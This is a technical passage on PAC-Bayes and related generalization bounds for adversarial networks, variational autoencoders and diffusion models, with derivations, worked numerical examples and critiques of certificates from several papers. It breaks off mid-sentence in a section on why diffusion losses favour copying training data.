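The PAC-Bayes bounds discussed so far assume that the empirical loss is an average with one term per data point. An adversarial network does not satisfy this assumption because its loss is a maximum over critics. A variational autoencoder has one loss per data point, but its encoder returns a separate distribution over codes for each point, whereas a PAC-Bayes posterior is a single distribution. Researchers have proved bounds for both models by changing one step of the usual proof.

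### A loss that is a maximum

Suppose a developer has $n$ real data points $x_i$ and draws $n$ samples $y_i$ from a generator. The loss is the largest difference in mean score that any allowed critic $f$ can produce:

$$D=\max_f\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(y_i)\Big].$$

A critic's score may change by at most 1 per unit of distance. As a toy example, let each real data point be a fair coin flip, written as 0 or 1, and let the generator flip a fair coin too. The best critic scores a flip $x$ as either $x$ or $-x$, so the loss is the absolute difference between the shares of ones in the real and generated flips. With 54 ones among 100 real flips and 47 among 100 generated flips, the loss is 0.07. The best critic depends on all 200 flips, so the loss is not a sum of independent terms, and the step that multiplies $n$ expectations together fails.

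The bounded-differences inequality, which Colin McDiarmid published in 1989, covers this case. It applies to any function $F$ of independent data points whose value moves by at most $c_i$ when someone replaces the $i$th point and leaves the others alone. The proof reveals the points one at a time and updates the expected value of $F$ after each. Given the points already revealed, the $i$th update has mean zero and a range of at most $c_i$, so Hoeffding's lemma limits its exponential moment to $e^{\lambda^2c_i^2/8}$. This limit is the same whatever the earlier points were, so the factors multiply even though the updates are not independent:

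$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(\mathbb{E}F-F)}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2\sum_i c_i^2/8}.$$

The Chernoff method then shows that $F$ is at least $\varepsilon$ below its mean with probability at most $\exp(-2\varepsilon^2/\sum_i c_i^2)$, which is McDiarmid's inequality. If $F$ is the average loss of a fixed model, each $c_i$ is $B/n$ and the bound is Hoeffding's inequality.

*PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Generative Models* (Mbacke, Clerc and Germain, 2023) applies the lemma to $D$. Let $f$ be the best critic for the current samples, and suppose one real point $x$ is replaced by $x'$. The difference between $f$'s mean scores on real and generated points changes by $|f(x)-f(x')|/n$. This is at most $\Delta/n$, where the *diameter* $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two points of the data space. The best critic for the new samples does at least as well as $f$, so $D$ falls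 by at most $\Delta/n$. Swapping the old and new samples shows that $D$ also rises by at most $\Delta/n$. The same argument works for a generated point, so the bound holds for all $2n$ points. Therefore $\sum_i c_i^2=2\Delta^2/n$, and the exponential moment is at most $e^{\lambda^2\Delta^2/(4n)}$.

The rest of the PAC-Bayes proof goes through unchanged. Let the empirical loss $\hat L(g)$ of a generator $g$ be the average of $D$ over fresh draws from the generator, and let the population loss $L(g)$ be the average of $\hat L(g)$ over fresh real samples of size $n$. With a prior π and a posterior ρ over generators,

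$$L(\rho)-\hat L(\rho)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda\Delta^2}{4n}.$$

The best λ gives a bound of $\Delta\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$. For a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, 50,000 data points and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.316Δ. A second version of the theorem covers a single generator drawn from ρ and replaces the KL divergence with the log-ratio.

The range term is twice as large as it needs to be. Because $\hat L(g)$ is an average over the generated samples, it depends only on the $n$ real points, and replacing one of those changes it by at most $\Delta/n$. McDiarmid's lemma then gives $\lambda\Delta^2/(8n)$, the same term as for an ordinary loss with range Δ, and the limit in the example drops to 0.224Δ. With $m$ generated samples and a separate constant for each kind of point, the term is $\frac{\lambda\Delta^2}{8}\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)$,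 which shrinks as $m$ grows. Mbacke and colleagues write that drawing more generated samples can't improve their bound, but this is only because their proof uses the larger of two constants for every point.

The analysis also covers the energy-based adversarial network, which under an ideal critic minimizes a multiple of the total variation distance. Critics may be any functions with scores between −1 and 1, so replacing a point changes the loss by at most $2/n$, and the bound doesn't depend on the diameter. The lemma gives a range term of $\lambda/n$, although the theorem has $4\lambda/n$. Two finite samples from a continuous distribution share no points, so if every such function is allowed, some critic scores all the real points 1 and all the generated points −1. The empirical loss is then 2, its maximum, even for a perfect generator.

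*Shedding a PAC-Bayesian Light on Adaptive Sliced-Wasserstein Distances* (Ohana, Nadjahi and colleagues, 2023) had already used McDiarmid's lemma in a PAC-Bayes proof. The sliced-Wasserstein distance projects data onto many lines and averages the one-dimensional Wasserstein distances. The paper's prior and posterior are distributions over the directions of these lines. The bound therefore limits how much worse directions chosen on one sample can be at separating two distributions on new data, and does not assess a trained generator.

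### What the critics can see

The population loss $L(g)$ in this theorem is the expected distance between finite samples of real and generated data, which can exceed the distance between the full distributions. In the coin example the two distributions are identical, so the distance between them is 0, but the expected difference between two samples of 100 flips is about 0.056. $L(g)$ is never smaller than the distance between the full distributions, as measured by the critics, because the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the average. An upper bound on $L(g)$ is therefore also an upper bound on that distance, which is the Wasserstein-1 distance when all critics of slope at most 1 are allowed.

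The excess over the true distance can be large in high dimension. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) considers a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions with variance $1/d$ in each dimension. Its points have length close to 1, and two independent points are usually about 1.41 apart. With 1,000 dimensions and a million sample points, the chance that a fresh point lies within 1.2 of any sample point is below one in ten thousand. Almost all the probability mass must therefore move at least 1.2 to reach the sample, so the Wasserstein distance between the distribution and the sample is above 1.1. Two independent samples are at least as far apart.

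It follows that a generator identical to the real distribution has a true distance of 0 and an empirical distance above 1.1. A generator that copies the training points has an empirical distance near 0 and a true distance above 1.1. Arora and colleagues conclude that the Wasserstein distance does not generalize when the number of samples grows only polynomially with the dimension. The same is true of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original adversarial network minimizes under ideal conditions. This divergence equals ln 2, its largest possible value, between a continuous distribution and any finite sample, and adding a little normal noise to the sample points barely lowers it.

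This result is consistent with the PAC-Bayes bound because the two works define the gap differently. Arora and colleagues compare the empirical distance with the distance between the full distributions. Mbacke and colleagues compare it with the expected distance for fresh samples of the same size, which is also above 1.1 in the normal example. The second gap can therefore be small even though the certificate stays above 1.1 for a perfect generator.

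Real critics are neural networks with a limited number of parameters, and for those the outlook is better. Arora and colleagues call the distance that such critics see the neural net distance. They prove that the empirical version is within ε of the true one, with high probability, if the number of samples is at least a constant times

$$\frac{p\,\ln(p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $p$ is the number of the critic's parameters. (The logarithm also contains a measure of how sharply scores respond to the parameters.) The proof is a union bound. It picks a finite set of critics such that every allowed critic behaves almost like one in the set, and applies a Hoeffding-type inequality to each. The logarithm of the size of the set is roughly $p$ times a logarithmic factor.

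In this argument, the trained generator adds nothing to the bound. If the mean score on the real sample is accurate for every critic at once, it is accurate no matter which generator training returns, and the generated samples can be fresh each time. The PAC-Bayes bound instead includes the generator's KL divergence and has no term for the critics' complexity. Stronger critics affect that bound by raising the empirical loss.

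*Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (2018) follows up this result by proving that no estimate has a worst-case error that scales better with the sample size, or with the size of the critic's weights, than the error of the plain empirical estimate.

The neural net distance generalizes because critics of limited capacity miss many differences between distributions. The same theorem, applied to a distribution and a sample of about $p/\varepsilon^2$ points from it (ignoring logarithms), shows that the critics cannot tell the two apart by more than ε. A generator that only reproduces those points can therefore achieve a neural net distance of at most ε. For a critic with one million parameters and ε = 0.1, the sample would have about 100 million points, times an unspecified constant. Giving the critic more training examples doesn't help, because its capacity is the limit. Arora and colleagues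 cite a 2017 follow-up experiment by Arora and Zhang that found this lack of diversity in practice. They also point out that if human vision works like a network of moderate size, a small neural net distance may be enough to make individual samples look realistic to people.

A small certificate for an adversarial network is therefore possible with weak critics, but it doesn't rule out a generator with few distinct outputs. A small certificate with unrestricted critics would rule out such a generator, but in high dimension it is impossible even for a perfect generator.

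### Certificates on synthetic data

Mbacke and colleagues computed certificates for two synthetic datasets of points in the plane, one with eight normal clusters in a ring and the other with 25 clusters in a grid. Normal distributions have no finite diameter, so the researchers cut off the tails to fit the ring inside a disc of radius 3.2 and the grid inside a square of side 8.2, which gives diameters of 6.4 and 11.6. They put normal noise on the generator's weights, trained by minimizing the bound with λ = $n$/1024, and estimated the average loss of ρ from 100 sampled generators.

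With this λ, the range term is $\Delta^2/4096$, or 0.010 for the ring and 0.033 for the grid, but each nat of KL divergence adds $1024/n$ to the bound. With 50,000 data points, the divergence would have to stay below about 5 nats to add less than 0.1. The posterior must therefore stay very close to the prior, and Mbacke and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to learn the prior's centre from part of the training data.

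The training and test losses were similar, and in some runs the test loss was slightly lower. The certificates were of the same order of magnitude as the test loss. At the largest of the seven noise levels tested (0.0000001 to 0.1), the generator didn't learn either distribution well.

A certificate computed from the trained critic's score can be too low. The theorem uses the best critic in the class, but training finds only a good one, which produces a smaller difference in scores. The size of the error depends on how well the critic was trained, and it is probably minor for clusters in the plane and serious for photographs.

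The paper by Mbacke and colleagues gives no certificates for real images. On MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, it reports only the Fréchet inception distance, a quality score that compares features of real and generated images (lower is better). The score was between 107 and 113 for noise levels up to 0.001, and 189 at 0.01. The bound depends on the critic's actual slope, which is unknown here because the slope was limited with a penalty during training.

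They see the diameter as a handicap for images, since the diameter of pixel space has little to do with the structure of the data. Their second theorem replaces it. Suppose the real data come from feeding uniformly random points of a $d$-dimensional cube with side 1 through an unknown function that stretches distances by at most a factor $K$, and that every candidate generator works the same way. Two points in the cube are at most $\sqrt d$ apart, so two outputs are at most $K\sqrt d$ apart, and the range term becomes

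$$\frac{\lambda K^2d}{4n}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions along which the data vary, which can be far below the number of pixels. But $K$ has to be large enough to cover the data, so if the two real images furthest apart are a distance $D$ apart, then $K\sqrt d\ge D$ and $K^2d$ can't be smaller than $D^2$. The theorem therefore improves on $\Delta^2$ only by leaving out regions of pixel space that contain no data and no generated samples. The first proof allows the same improvement directly if $\Delta$ is replaced by the largest distance between possible samples. Mbacke and colleagues also know of no estimate of $K$ for any real dataset.

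When λ is proportional to $\sqrt n$ and the KL divergence stays fixed, both of Mbacke and colleagues' bounds on the gap shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. Earlier work on Wasserstein networks obtained the much slower rate $n^{-1/d}$. Mbacke and colleagues explain that the earlier results address the harder question of how quickly the trained generator approaches the best one available, while their own bounds cover only how quickly one generator's empirical loss approaches its population loss.

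### Clipping an autoencoder's reconstruction loss

Chérief-Abdellatif, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On PAC-Bayesian reconstruction guarantees for VAEs*, take the more conventional approach of treating the weights of a variational autoencoder's encoder and decoder as the model. They put normal distributions on the weights and bound the reconstruction loss. Each pixel in their images is either black or white, and the decoder predicts the probability that it is white. The loss is the log-loss of the true pixels, averaged over the codes that the encoder might draw.

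To make this loss bounded, they keep every predicted probability between 0.005 and 0.995. As with smoothing for language models, the loss is still the log-loss of a usable model. Its range is then ln 199 = 5.3 nats on one pixel and about 4,150 nats on a 28 × 28 image. They divide by the range to get a loss between 0 and 1 and apply the standard bounds. A gap of 0.01 on this scale is a difference of about 41 nats per image.

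Training and evaluation use different bounds. The training bound averages over noisy weights and includes the distance the weights have moved, with separate terms for the encoder and decoder. The evaluation bound is the binary-KL bound for a single network drawn from the posterior. The final certificate applies this bound to the weights without noise, on the grounds that noise of 0.01 changes the reconstruction loss by only about 0.01. This is an approximation, so the certificate is not strictly guaranteed.

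The experiments used MNIST and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters with 24,345 training images. Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues compared their method with the β-VAE, a variational autoencoder that multiplies the KL term in its loss by a number β. The certificates were vacuous for the β-VAEs but not for the networks trained on the PAC-Bayes bound, whose test reconstruction loss was as low as that of the best β-VAE, which had β = 0.1.

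Multiplying the penalty for moving the weights by 0.0001 during training improved the test loss, but the weights moved far from the prior and the certificates became vacuous. The gap between training and test loss still stayed small on both datasets, so a vacuous certificate is poor evidence of overfitting. Learning the prior's centre from data mattered less than it usually does for classifiers. Starting from a prior centred at zero, with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and the reduced penalty, gave a competitive test loss.

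The bound covers only reconstruction because it leaves out the KL term that keeps the encoder's codes close to the standard normal distribution used for generation. The encoder could therefore place its codes far from that distribution, and the decoder would then reconstruct images well but produce meaningless ones when given codes sampled from it. Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues say that they do not study generation, and they suggest choosing the distribution of codes after training the encoder and decoder. Mbacke and colleagues describe the result as an analysis of a reconstruction model rather than a generative one.

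### Treating the codes as the models

In a second 2023 paper, *Statistical Guarantees for Variational Autoencoders using PAC-Bayesian Theory*, Mbacke, Clerc and Germain keep the KL term by interpreting the autoencoder differently. The decoder $g$ is fixed, and a "model" in the PAC-Bayes sense is a single code $z$. The prior $p$ is the standard normal distribution from which the autoencoder samples codes to generate data. The posterior is the encoder's distribution $q_i$, which differs for each training point $x_i$. The loss of a code $z$ on a data point $x$ is the unsquared distance $\|x-g(z)\|$. When the data space has diameter Δ, this distance varies by at most Δ as $x$ varies, so Hoeffding's lemma applies.

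This proof draws $n$ codes from the prior, one for each data point, whereas an ordinary PAC-Bayes proof draws a single model. Since the data points are independent, the exponential moment is still a product of $n$ factors and is at most $e^{\lambda^2\Delta^2/(8n)}$. After Markov's inequality, the change of measure replaces the prior on each code with its own $q_i$, so the bound contains a sum of $n$ KL divergences instead of the usual one.

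The result limits the distance between the real data and the *regenerated distribution*, which comes from picking a training point at random, encoding it and decoding the code. Write $\hat R$ for the average reconstruction distance on the $n$ points and $k$ for the average of the $n$ KL divergences. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all encoders at once,

$$W_1\le\hat R+\frac{nk+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda\Delta^2}{8n}.$$

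With λ = $n$, the first two terms are the usual training loss of a variational autoencoder, except that the reconstruction error is not squared and there is a negligible confidence term. This is attractive because the developer needs no extra noise in the weights and no new training method.

A second theorem covers generation from the prior, a standard normal distribution. Its bound has an extra term, the decoder's maximum stretching factor times the average of $\sqrt{\|\mu_i\|^2+\|\sigma_i-1\|^2}$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the means and standard deviations of $q_i$, the encoder's distribution for $x_i$. This term is zero only if every $q_i$ equals the prior, in which case the codes carry no information about the images and reconstruction fails.

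### Does the autoencoder bound shrink with more data?

Mbacke and colleagues deduce a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ from these theorems, using λ of about $\sqrt n$. They add that λ of about $n$ gives the faster rate $1/n$, but that the bound then settles at a number above the empirical loss. These rates describe the confidence and range terms. The KL term behaves differently, because it is a sum with one entry per data point. With λ = $\sqrt n$ it equals $k\sqrt n$, which grows with the sample. If $k$ stays fixed, the best λ is $n\sqrt{8k}/\Delta$ (ignoring δ), and what remains is

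$$\Delta\sqrt{k/2}$$

at any sample size. The table gives the amount that the bound adds to the reconstruction error, in a space of diameter 1 and with δ = 0.05.

| Average KL per data point, $k$ | Best λ, any large $n$ | λ = √n, $n$ = 50,000 | λ = √n, $n$ = 5,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 0.22 | 22 | 224 |
| 1 nat | 0.71 | 224 | 2,236 |
| 10 nats | 2.24 | 2,236 | 22,361 |

No two points in the space are more than Δ apart, so the bound can be informative only if $k$ is below 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. The bound for lists of models set the same limit on the length of a model's description per training example. Here the codes replace the description, and their total length grows with every new image. An average of 2 nats is enough to pick one of about seven equally likely alternatives, which is not much for describing a picture. The $1/\sqrt n$ rate would hold if $k$ fell in proportion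 to $1/n$, but then the codes would soon carry almost no information.

A bound below Δ is also a weak guarantee, and this proof method cannot give a much smaller one. The proof bounds the average distance between a real point and an independently drawn regenerated point, rather than the Wasserstein distance itself. If an autoencoder regenerates a fair coin perfectly, the Wasserstein distance is 0, but two independent flips are 0.5 apart on average, so the bound is at least 0.5. A generator that always outputs 0 also has a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 from the coin.

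In general, the average distance from real points to independent regenerated ones is at least the average distance from real points to the best single point. The latter is the Wasserstein distance of a generator that always outputs that one point. On all but a fraction δ of samples, the certificate can't be lower than this distance, however good the autoencoder is and however much data there is, so it is vacuous by the usual definition.

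Experiments on synthetic data are consistent with this. Mbacke and colleagues trained autoencoders on two clusters of points in the plane, with a diameter of 2.67. Across the values of λ they tried, the smallest total for the terms of the Wasserstein bound is 2.87, more than the diameter, with $k$ close to 1.9 nats. For a ring of points with a diameter of 3.80, the smallest total is 4.49.

The paper's theorem on reconstruction is even looser. To cover new images, it assumes that the encoder and decoder stretch distances by at most $K_\phi$ and $K_\theta$, and it adds $K_\phi K_\theta\Delta$ to the bound. This term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. The developer can't make it small by design either. If the autoencoder reconstructs the two data points furthest apart with small errors, its outputs for them must also be almost $\Delta$ apart, so $K_\phi K_\theta$ must be nearly 1 or more. In the experiment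 with two clusters, both factors were 2 and the term was 10.67. The best certificate for the reconstruction error was 13.54, whereas the error on test data was 0.27.

Both theorems hold for all encoders but for only one decoder, which must not depend on the data in the bound. Since training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, Mbacke and colleagues say that a certificate must use data that was not used to train either of them. Learning a prior on half the data and then training on all of it would not remove this requirement, because the loss function contains the decoder and would still depend on the data in the bound. A union bound over a finite list of decoders would remove it, but the list would have to be very long. *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models* gives an information-theoretic bound that also covers the decoder.

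A developer who has to set fresh data aside anyway can apply Hoeffding's inequality for a held-out test set to the autoencoder's reconstruction error. With the 20,000 fresh points used in the two-cluster experiment and δ = 0.05, the inequality adds 0.0087Δ, or 0.023, to the average error, provided that the decoder's outputs stay within the data space. The resulting upper bound on the reconstruction error is about 0.30, compared with 13.54 from the PAC-Bayes theorem for the same network.

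## What do the bounds say about diffusion models, whose loss is lowest when they copy?

A diffusion model's empirical loss is an average with one term per data point, so Hoeffding's inequality and the PAC-Bayes argument apply without the changes that adversarial networks and autoencoders required. But the function with the lowest empirical loss generates copies of the training examples, which matters when interpreting a bound on the gap.

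### The denoising loss

Let $z$ be a clean data point, such as an image, and let noise build up on it for a time $t$. The noisy version is

$$x_t=e^{-t}z+\sigma_t\varepsilon,\qquad \sigma_t^2=1-e^{-2t},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. At $t=0$ this is the clean image, and by $t=5$ it is almost pure noise. To turn noise back into images, a sampler needs the *score*, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. It equals

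$$\frac{e^{-t}\,\mathbb{E}[z\mid x_t]-x_t}{\sigma_t^2},$$

so knowing the score is the same as knowing the average of all the clean images that could lie behind a given noisy one.

Nobody can compute the score without knowing the data distribution. Denoising score matching replaces it with a target that the developer does know, $-\varepsilon/\sigma_t$, because the developer drew the noise. For a network $h$ and data points $z_1,\dots,z_n$,

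$$\ell(h,z)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\Big\|h(x_t,t)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_t}\Big\|^2,\qquad \hat L(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(h,z_i).$$

A network that predicts the noise has the same loss, except that the squared error in the noise is divided by $\sigma_t^2$. The usual training objective omits this division and so gives less weight to low noise levels. Because $\ell$ averages over the noise, the data points are the only source of randomness in $\hat L$.

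### The score error in three parts

*Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* starts from an earlier theorem about the generated distribution. Up to a constant factor,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})\;\lesssim\;e^{-2T}\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{normal})+T\,\mathcal{E}(h)+s\,J.$$

Here $T$ is the total noising time, $s$ is the sampler's time step and $J$ is a constant that depends on the data distribution. Increasing $T$ shrinks the first term, and decreasing $s$ shrinks the last. The middle term contains the *score error* $\mathcal{E}(h)$, the average squared difference between the network's output and the true score on fresh data with noise added.

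No network can predict the noise perfectly, because different clean images can produce the same noisy one. Even the true score $h^*$ therefore has a positive population loss, $C$, and any other network has a population loss of $C+\mathcal{E}(h)$. The same is true on the training set. The lowest possible empirical loss, $\hat C$, belongs to the *empirical score* $\hat h$, which is the score of the noised training set. Any other network has an empirical loss of $\hat C+\hat{\mathcal{E}}(h)$, where $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(h)$ is its average squared difference from $\hat h$ on noised training data. Subtracting gives

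$$\mathcal{E}(h)=\hat{\mathcal{E}}(h)+\big[L(h)-\hat L(h)\big]+(\hat C-C).$$

Training reduces $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(h)$, and the square bracket is the generalization gap. The last part, the concentration term, is the same for every network. Its average over samples is never positive because $\hat C$ is at most $\hat L(h^*)$, whose average is $C$. Training losses tend to be low for the same reason. A statement that holds with probability $1-\delta$ still needs a limit on how far the term can rise above its average.

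### Where Hoeffding's inequality enters

By convention, *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* doubles the score, which multiplies every loss by 4. Measuring scores relative to that of the standard normal distribution changes none of the differences between them, and the target for a data point $z$ then has a mean squared length of $4e^{-2t}\|z\|^2$ plus a constant. The lowest possible loss is the mean squared length of the target minus that of the best prediction, so

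$$\hat C-C=4\,\mathbb{E}_t[e^{-2t}]\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\|z_i\|^2-\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2\Big)+4\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[I_t-\hat I_t\big].$$

$I_t$ is the mean squared length of the score of the noised real distribution, and $\hat I_t$ is the same quantity for the noised sample. If all the data lie in a ball of radius $D$, the squared length of a data point is between 0 and $D^2$. Hoeffding's inequality with $B=D^2$ then limits the first part to

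$$4D^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\;\mathbb{E}_t[e^{-2t}].$$

The theorem uses Hoeffding's inequality only to estimate the average squared length of a data point. For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, with pixel values between −1 and 1, $D^2$ is 3,072. At δ = 0.05, this step adds about 34 nats per image to the KL bound, or 0.011 nats per pixel value. Both figures must be multiplied by the theorem's unstated constant.

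The second part is harder to control. The paper bounds it through the Wasserstein distance between the noised sample and the noised real distribution, at the lowest noise level the sampler uses. The known limit on the average square of that distance is of order

$$\frac1n\exp\!\Big(\frac{2D^2}{e^{s}-1}\Big).$$

For a fixed time step, this leads to a bound on the KL divergence that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. But as the time step gets smaller, less noise blurs the sample and the bound's constant grows exponentially. With $D=1$, the exponential factor is about $2\times10^8$ for a step of 0.1 and about $10^{86}$ for a step of 0.01.

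This growth comes from the proof, not from the quantity itself. Since $\hat C\le\hat L(h^*)$ and $C=L(h^*)$, the concentration term is at most $\hat L(h^*)-L(h^*)$. The true score doesn't depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed model applies. For data in a ball of radius $D$, the loss of the true score has a range of at most about $6.6D^2/(sT)$, so the bound depends on the time step as $1/s$ instead of exponentially. With $D=1$, $s=0.01$, $T=5$, 50,000 data points and δ = 0.05, the bound on the concentration term is 0.72.

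### Two bounds on the gap

The gap itself depends on training, and the paper borrows two theorems from work on classifiers. One covers stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a version of gradient descent that adds normal noise to the weights at every step. Each step subtracts a gradient $g_k$ times a step size $\eta$, then adds noise of variance $2\eta/\beta$. The larger β is, the less noise there is. If the loss is sub-Gaussian with variance parameter $\tau^2$ for every choice of weights, and training uses no weight decay, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

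$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{gap}\mid\text{data}\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{2\tau}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_k\eta\,\mathbb{E}\|g_k\|^2+\ln\frac3\delta}.$$

This is a PAC-Bayes bound. The prior is the distribution that the weights would have if training added the noise but no gradients. A gradient step moves the centre of the noise by $\eta\|g_k\|$, which adds $\beta\eta\|g_k\|^2/4$ nats to the KL divergence, and the sum over all steps is an upper bound on the divergence between posterior and prior. For β = 10,000, a step size of 0.001 and 100,000 steps, this upper bound is 250,000 nats times the mean squared gradient norm. With 8,192 data points, the mean squared norm has to stay below about 0.03 to keep the upper bound below one nat per data point.

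The other theorem covers Adam, the optimizer that most developers use. It assumes a loss range $B$ and looks at the path that the weights follow near the end of training. Let $E^1$ be the total length of the shortest tree that connects all the points on this path, where the distance between two sets of weights is the average difference between their losses on the training examples. Then, for every set of weights on the path,

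$$L(h)-\hat L(h)\;\lesssim\;B\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(1+4\sqrt n\,E^1/B\big)+1+I_\infty+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$I_\infty$ is a form of mutual information that measures how strongly the path depends on the particular training set. It plays the role that the KL divergence plays in a PAC-Bayes bound. According to the paper, $I_\infty$ is hard to estimate.

### What the experiments measured

The Langevin experiments used points in four dimensions from a mixture of nine normal clusters, with five sample sizes from 512 to 8,192. The researchers plotted $\sqrt{\eta\beta\langle\|g\|^2\rangle/n}$ instead of the bound, where the angle brackets stand for an average over training steps. This quantity correlated well with the measured gap, especially when β was large, but exceeded it. The bound is larger still, by a factor of about 450τ, because it sums the squared gradients over 100,000 steps instead of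 averaging them. The researchers did not measure τ. They expect the sub-Gaussian assumption to hold in simple settings such as image datasets, but they did not verify it.

The first theorem does not cover Adam, which adds no Gaussian noise. As a heuristic, the researchers replaced β with the batch size divided by the step size. They tested the resulting quantity and $E^1$ on photographs of butterflies (702 for training) and flowers (1,020), and both quantities correlated very well with the gap. On MNIST the correlation was weaker for some runs, apparently because training had not converged.

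The bound contains only the logarithm of $E^1$, so a correlation with $E^1$ is not the same as a correlation with the bound. The table shows three of the 16 flower runs. Its last column is the formula's value for a loss range of 1 and δ = 0.05, leaving out $I_\infty$ and the unstated constant.

| Learning rate, batch size | Training loss | Test loss | Gap | $E^1$ | Formula without $I_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
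| 0.0001, 4 | 0.030 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 481 | 0.121 |
| 0.0001, 128 | 0.007 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 637 | 0.122 |
| 0.00001, 128 | 0.009 | 0.136 | 0.128 | 1,005 | 0.124 |

The gap nearly triples from the first run to the last, while the formula's value rises by about 2%. In the last run that value is below the measured gap, so the omitted terms matter and the value is not a guaranteed upper bound. The experiments support using $E^1$ and the gradient norms as warning signs when comparing training runs. Of the three runs, the one with the highest training loss had the lowest test loss.

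*PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains diffusion models for robot control on a PAC-Bayes objective, but multiplies the objective's KL term by 0.0001 or less. It reports held-out denoising errors and task success instead of a certificate.

### Noising as an encoder

*Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models* treats a diffusion model as an autoencoder. The encoder $E$ adds noise to a data point for a time $T$, and the generator removes it. The paper's gap is the expected loss between a fresh data point and an independently generated one, minus the empirical reconstruction loss, averaged over training sets. If the loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter $R$, the size of this gap is at most

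$$\frac{\sqrt2\,R}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(E(z_i)\,\|\,\pi\big)+I(\hat z_i;z_i\mid c_i)}.$$

π is the distribution from which generation starts, $c_i$ is the code for training point $z_i$, and $\hat z_i$ is the generator's output from that code. The KL term measures how much the code reveals about the training point. The mutual information $I$ measures how much more the output reveals once the code is known, so it is zero for a generator that has learned nothing from $z_i$.

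For ordinary autoencoders, this second term covers the trained decoder, which the theorems by Mbacke and colleagues leave out. In an MNIST experiment, their bound, computed on the training data for a trained decoder, fell below the test loss, while the new bound followed it closely.

An average over the per-point codes does not shrink as the training set grows, which made the autoencoder certificates useless. A diffusion model can avoid this problem because its encoder has no weights and the developer can add as much noise as desired. With the paper's noise schedule, an image of 3,072 pixel values, each −1 or 1, has a KL term of 334 nats at $T=0.4$, 2.4 nats at $T=0.8$ and 0.07 nats at $T=1$.

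In the generator's term, by contrast, the limit on the mutual information per training point grows with $T$ if the score never exceeds a fixed length, because a longer denoising process has more steps at which the trained network can pass on information about its training data. This limit also shrinks like $1/n$. The bound is therefore tightest at an intermediate value of $T$. Franzese and colleagues described a trade-off in diffusion time for the training loss in 2023, and the new theorem gives an explicit form of it for generalization.

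The paper estimated the bound for points on a two-dimensional spiral (the "Swiss roll"). With 200 training points, both the estimated bound and the estimated KL divergence on test data were lowest for $T$ between about 0.4 and 0.6, where the generated points also looked best. For models trained on only 16 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, the bound was lowest near $T=0.8$. At poorly chosen values of $T$, the models generated noise, duplicates, or all-black or all-white images. The KL divergence and likelihood estimated from 100 test images did not show this trade-off, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of estimating them in high dimensions. On the full datasets, the likelihood of 10,000 test images did show it.

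These numbers are estimates rather than guaranteed bounds. The theorem holds on average over training sets, so it doesn't provide a 95% confidence bound for one trained model. The paper approximated one term with a kernel density estimate and averaged over five training sets, and $R$ is a property of the unknown data distribution. The mutual information can also be infinite for generators that add no noise as they run, which include many popular samplers. The location of the minimum is more useful than the height of the curve, because a developer can use it to choose $T$ from training data alone.

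### Why the lowest loss belongs to a copy

For a noisy input, the empirical score's estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of the training images, with most of the weight on those closest to the input.

Suppose the data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10, the training set consists of 2 and 5, and the noisy input is 3. (The factor $e^{-t}$ is close to 1 at low noise and can be ignored.) If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the weights are 0.59 and 0.41 and the guess is 3.2. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the weight on the 2 is above 0.99 and the guess is 2.01, whereas someone who knew the real distribution would guess 3. As the noise shrinks during generation, the sampler follows these guesses to one of the training numbers and stops there.

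*Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Rebeschini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the empirical denoising loss has only one minimizer, the empirical score. The loss averages over every possible noisy version of each training point, which determines the minimizer everywhere. A classifier, by contrast, can often fit its training labels perfectly in many different ways, some of which work well on new data. When the researchers ran a sampler with the empirical score of CIFAR-10, it returned images from the dataset.

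The true score has a higher training loss than the copying function. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that the difference at each noise level is the average squared distance between the two functions on noised training data. For data in well-separated clusters in $d$ dimensions, the difference is at least of order $d/\sigma_t^2$ at low noise, even when the number of training points is any fixed power of $d$. Measured as error in the predicted noise, this is at least a constant amount per pixel, however low the noise is. A powerful optimizer with a large enough network will therefore tend towards copying.

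The same work shows that a network needs to grow with the number of training points to represent the empirical score, while a compact network can represent the true score.

From the definitions of the two losses, it follows that

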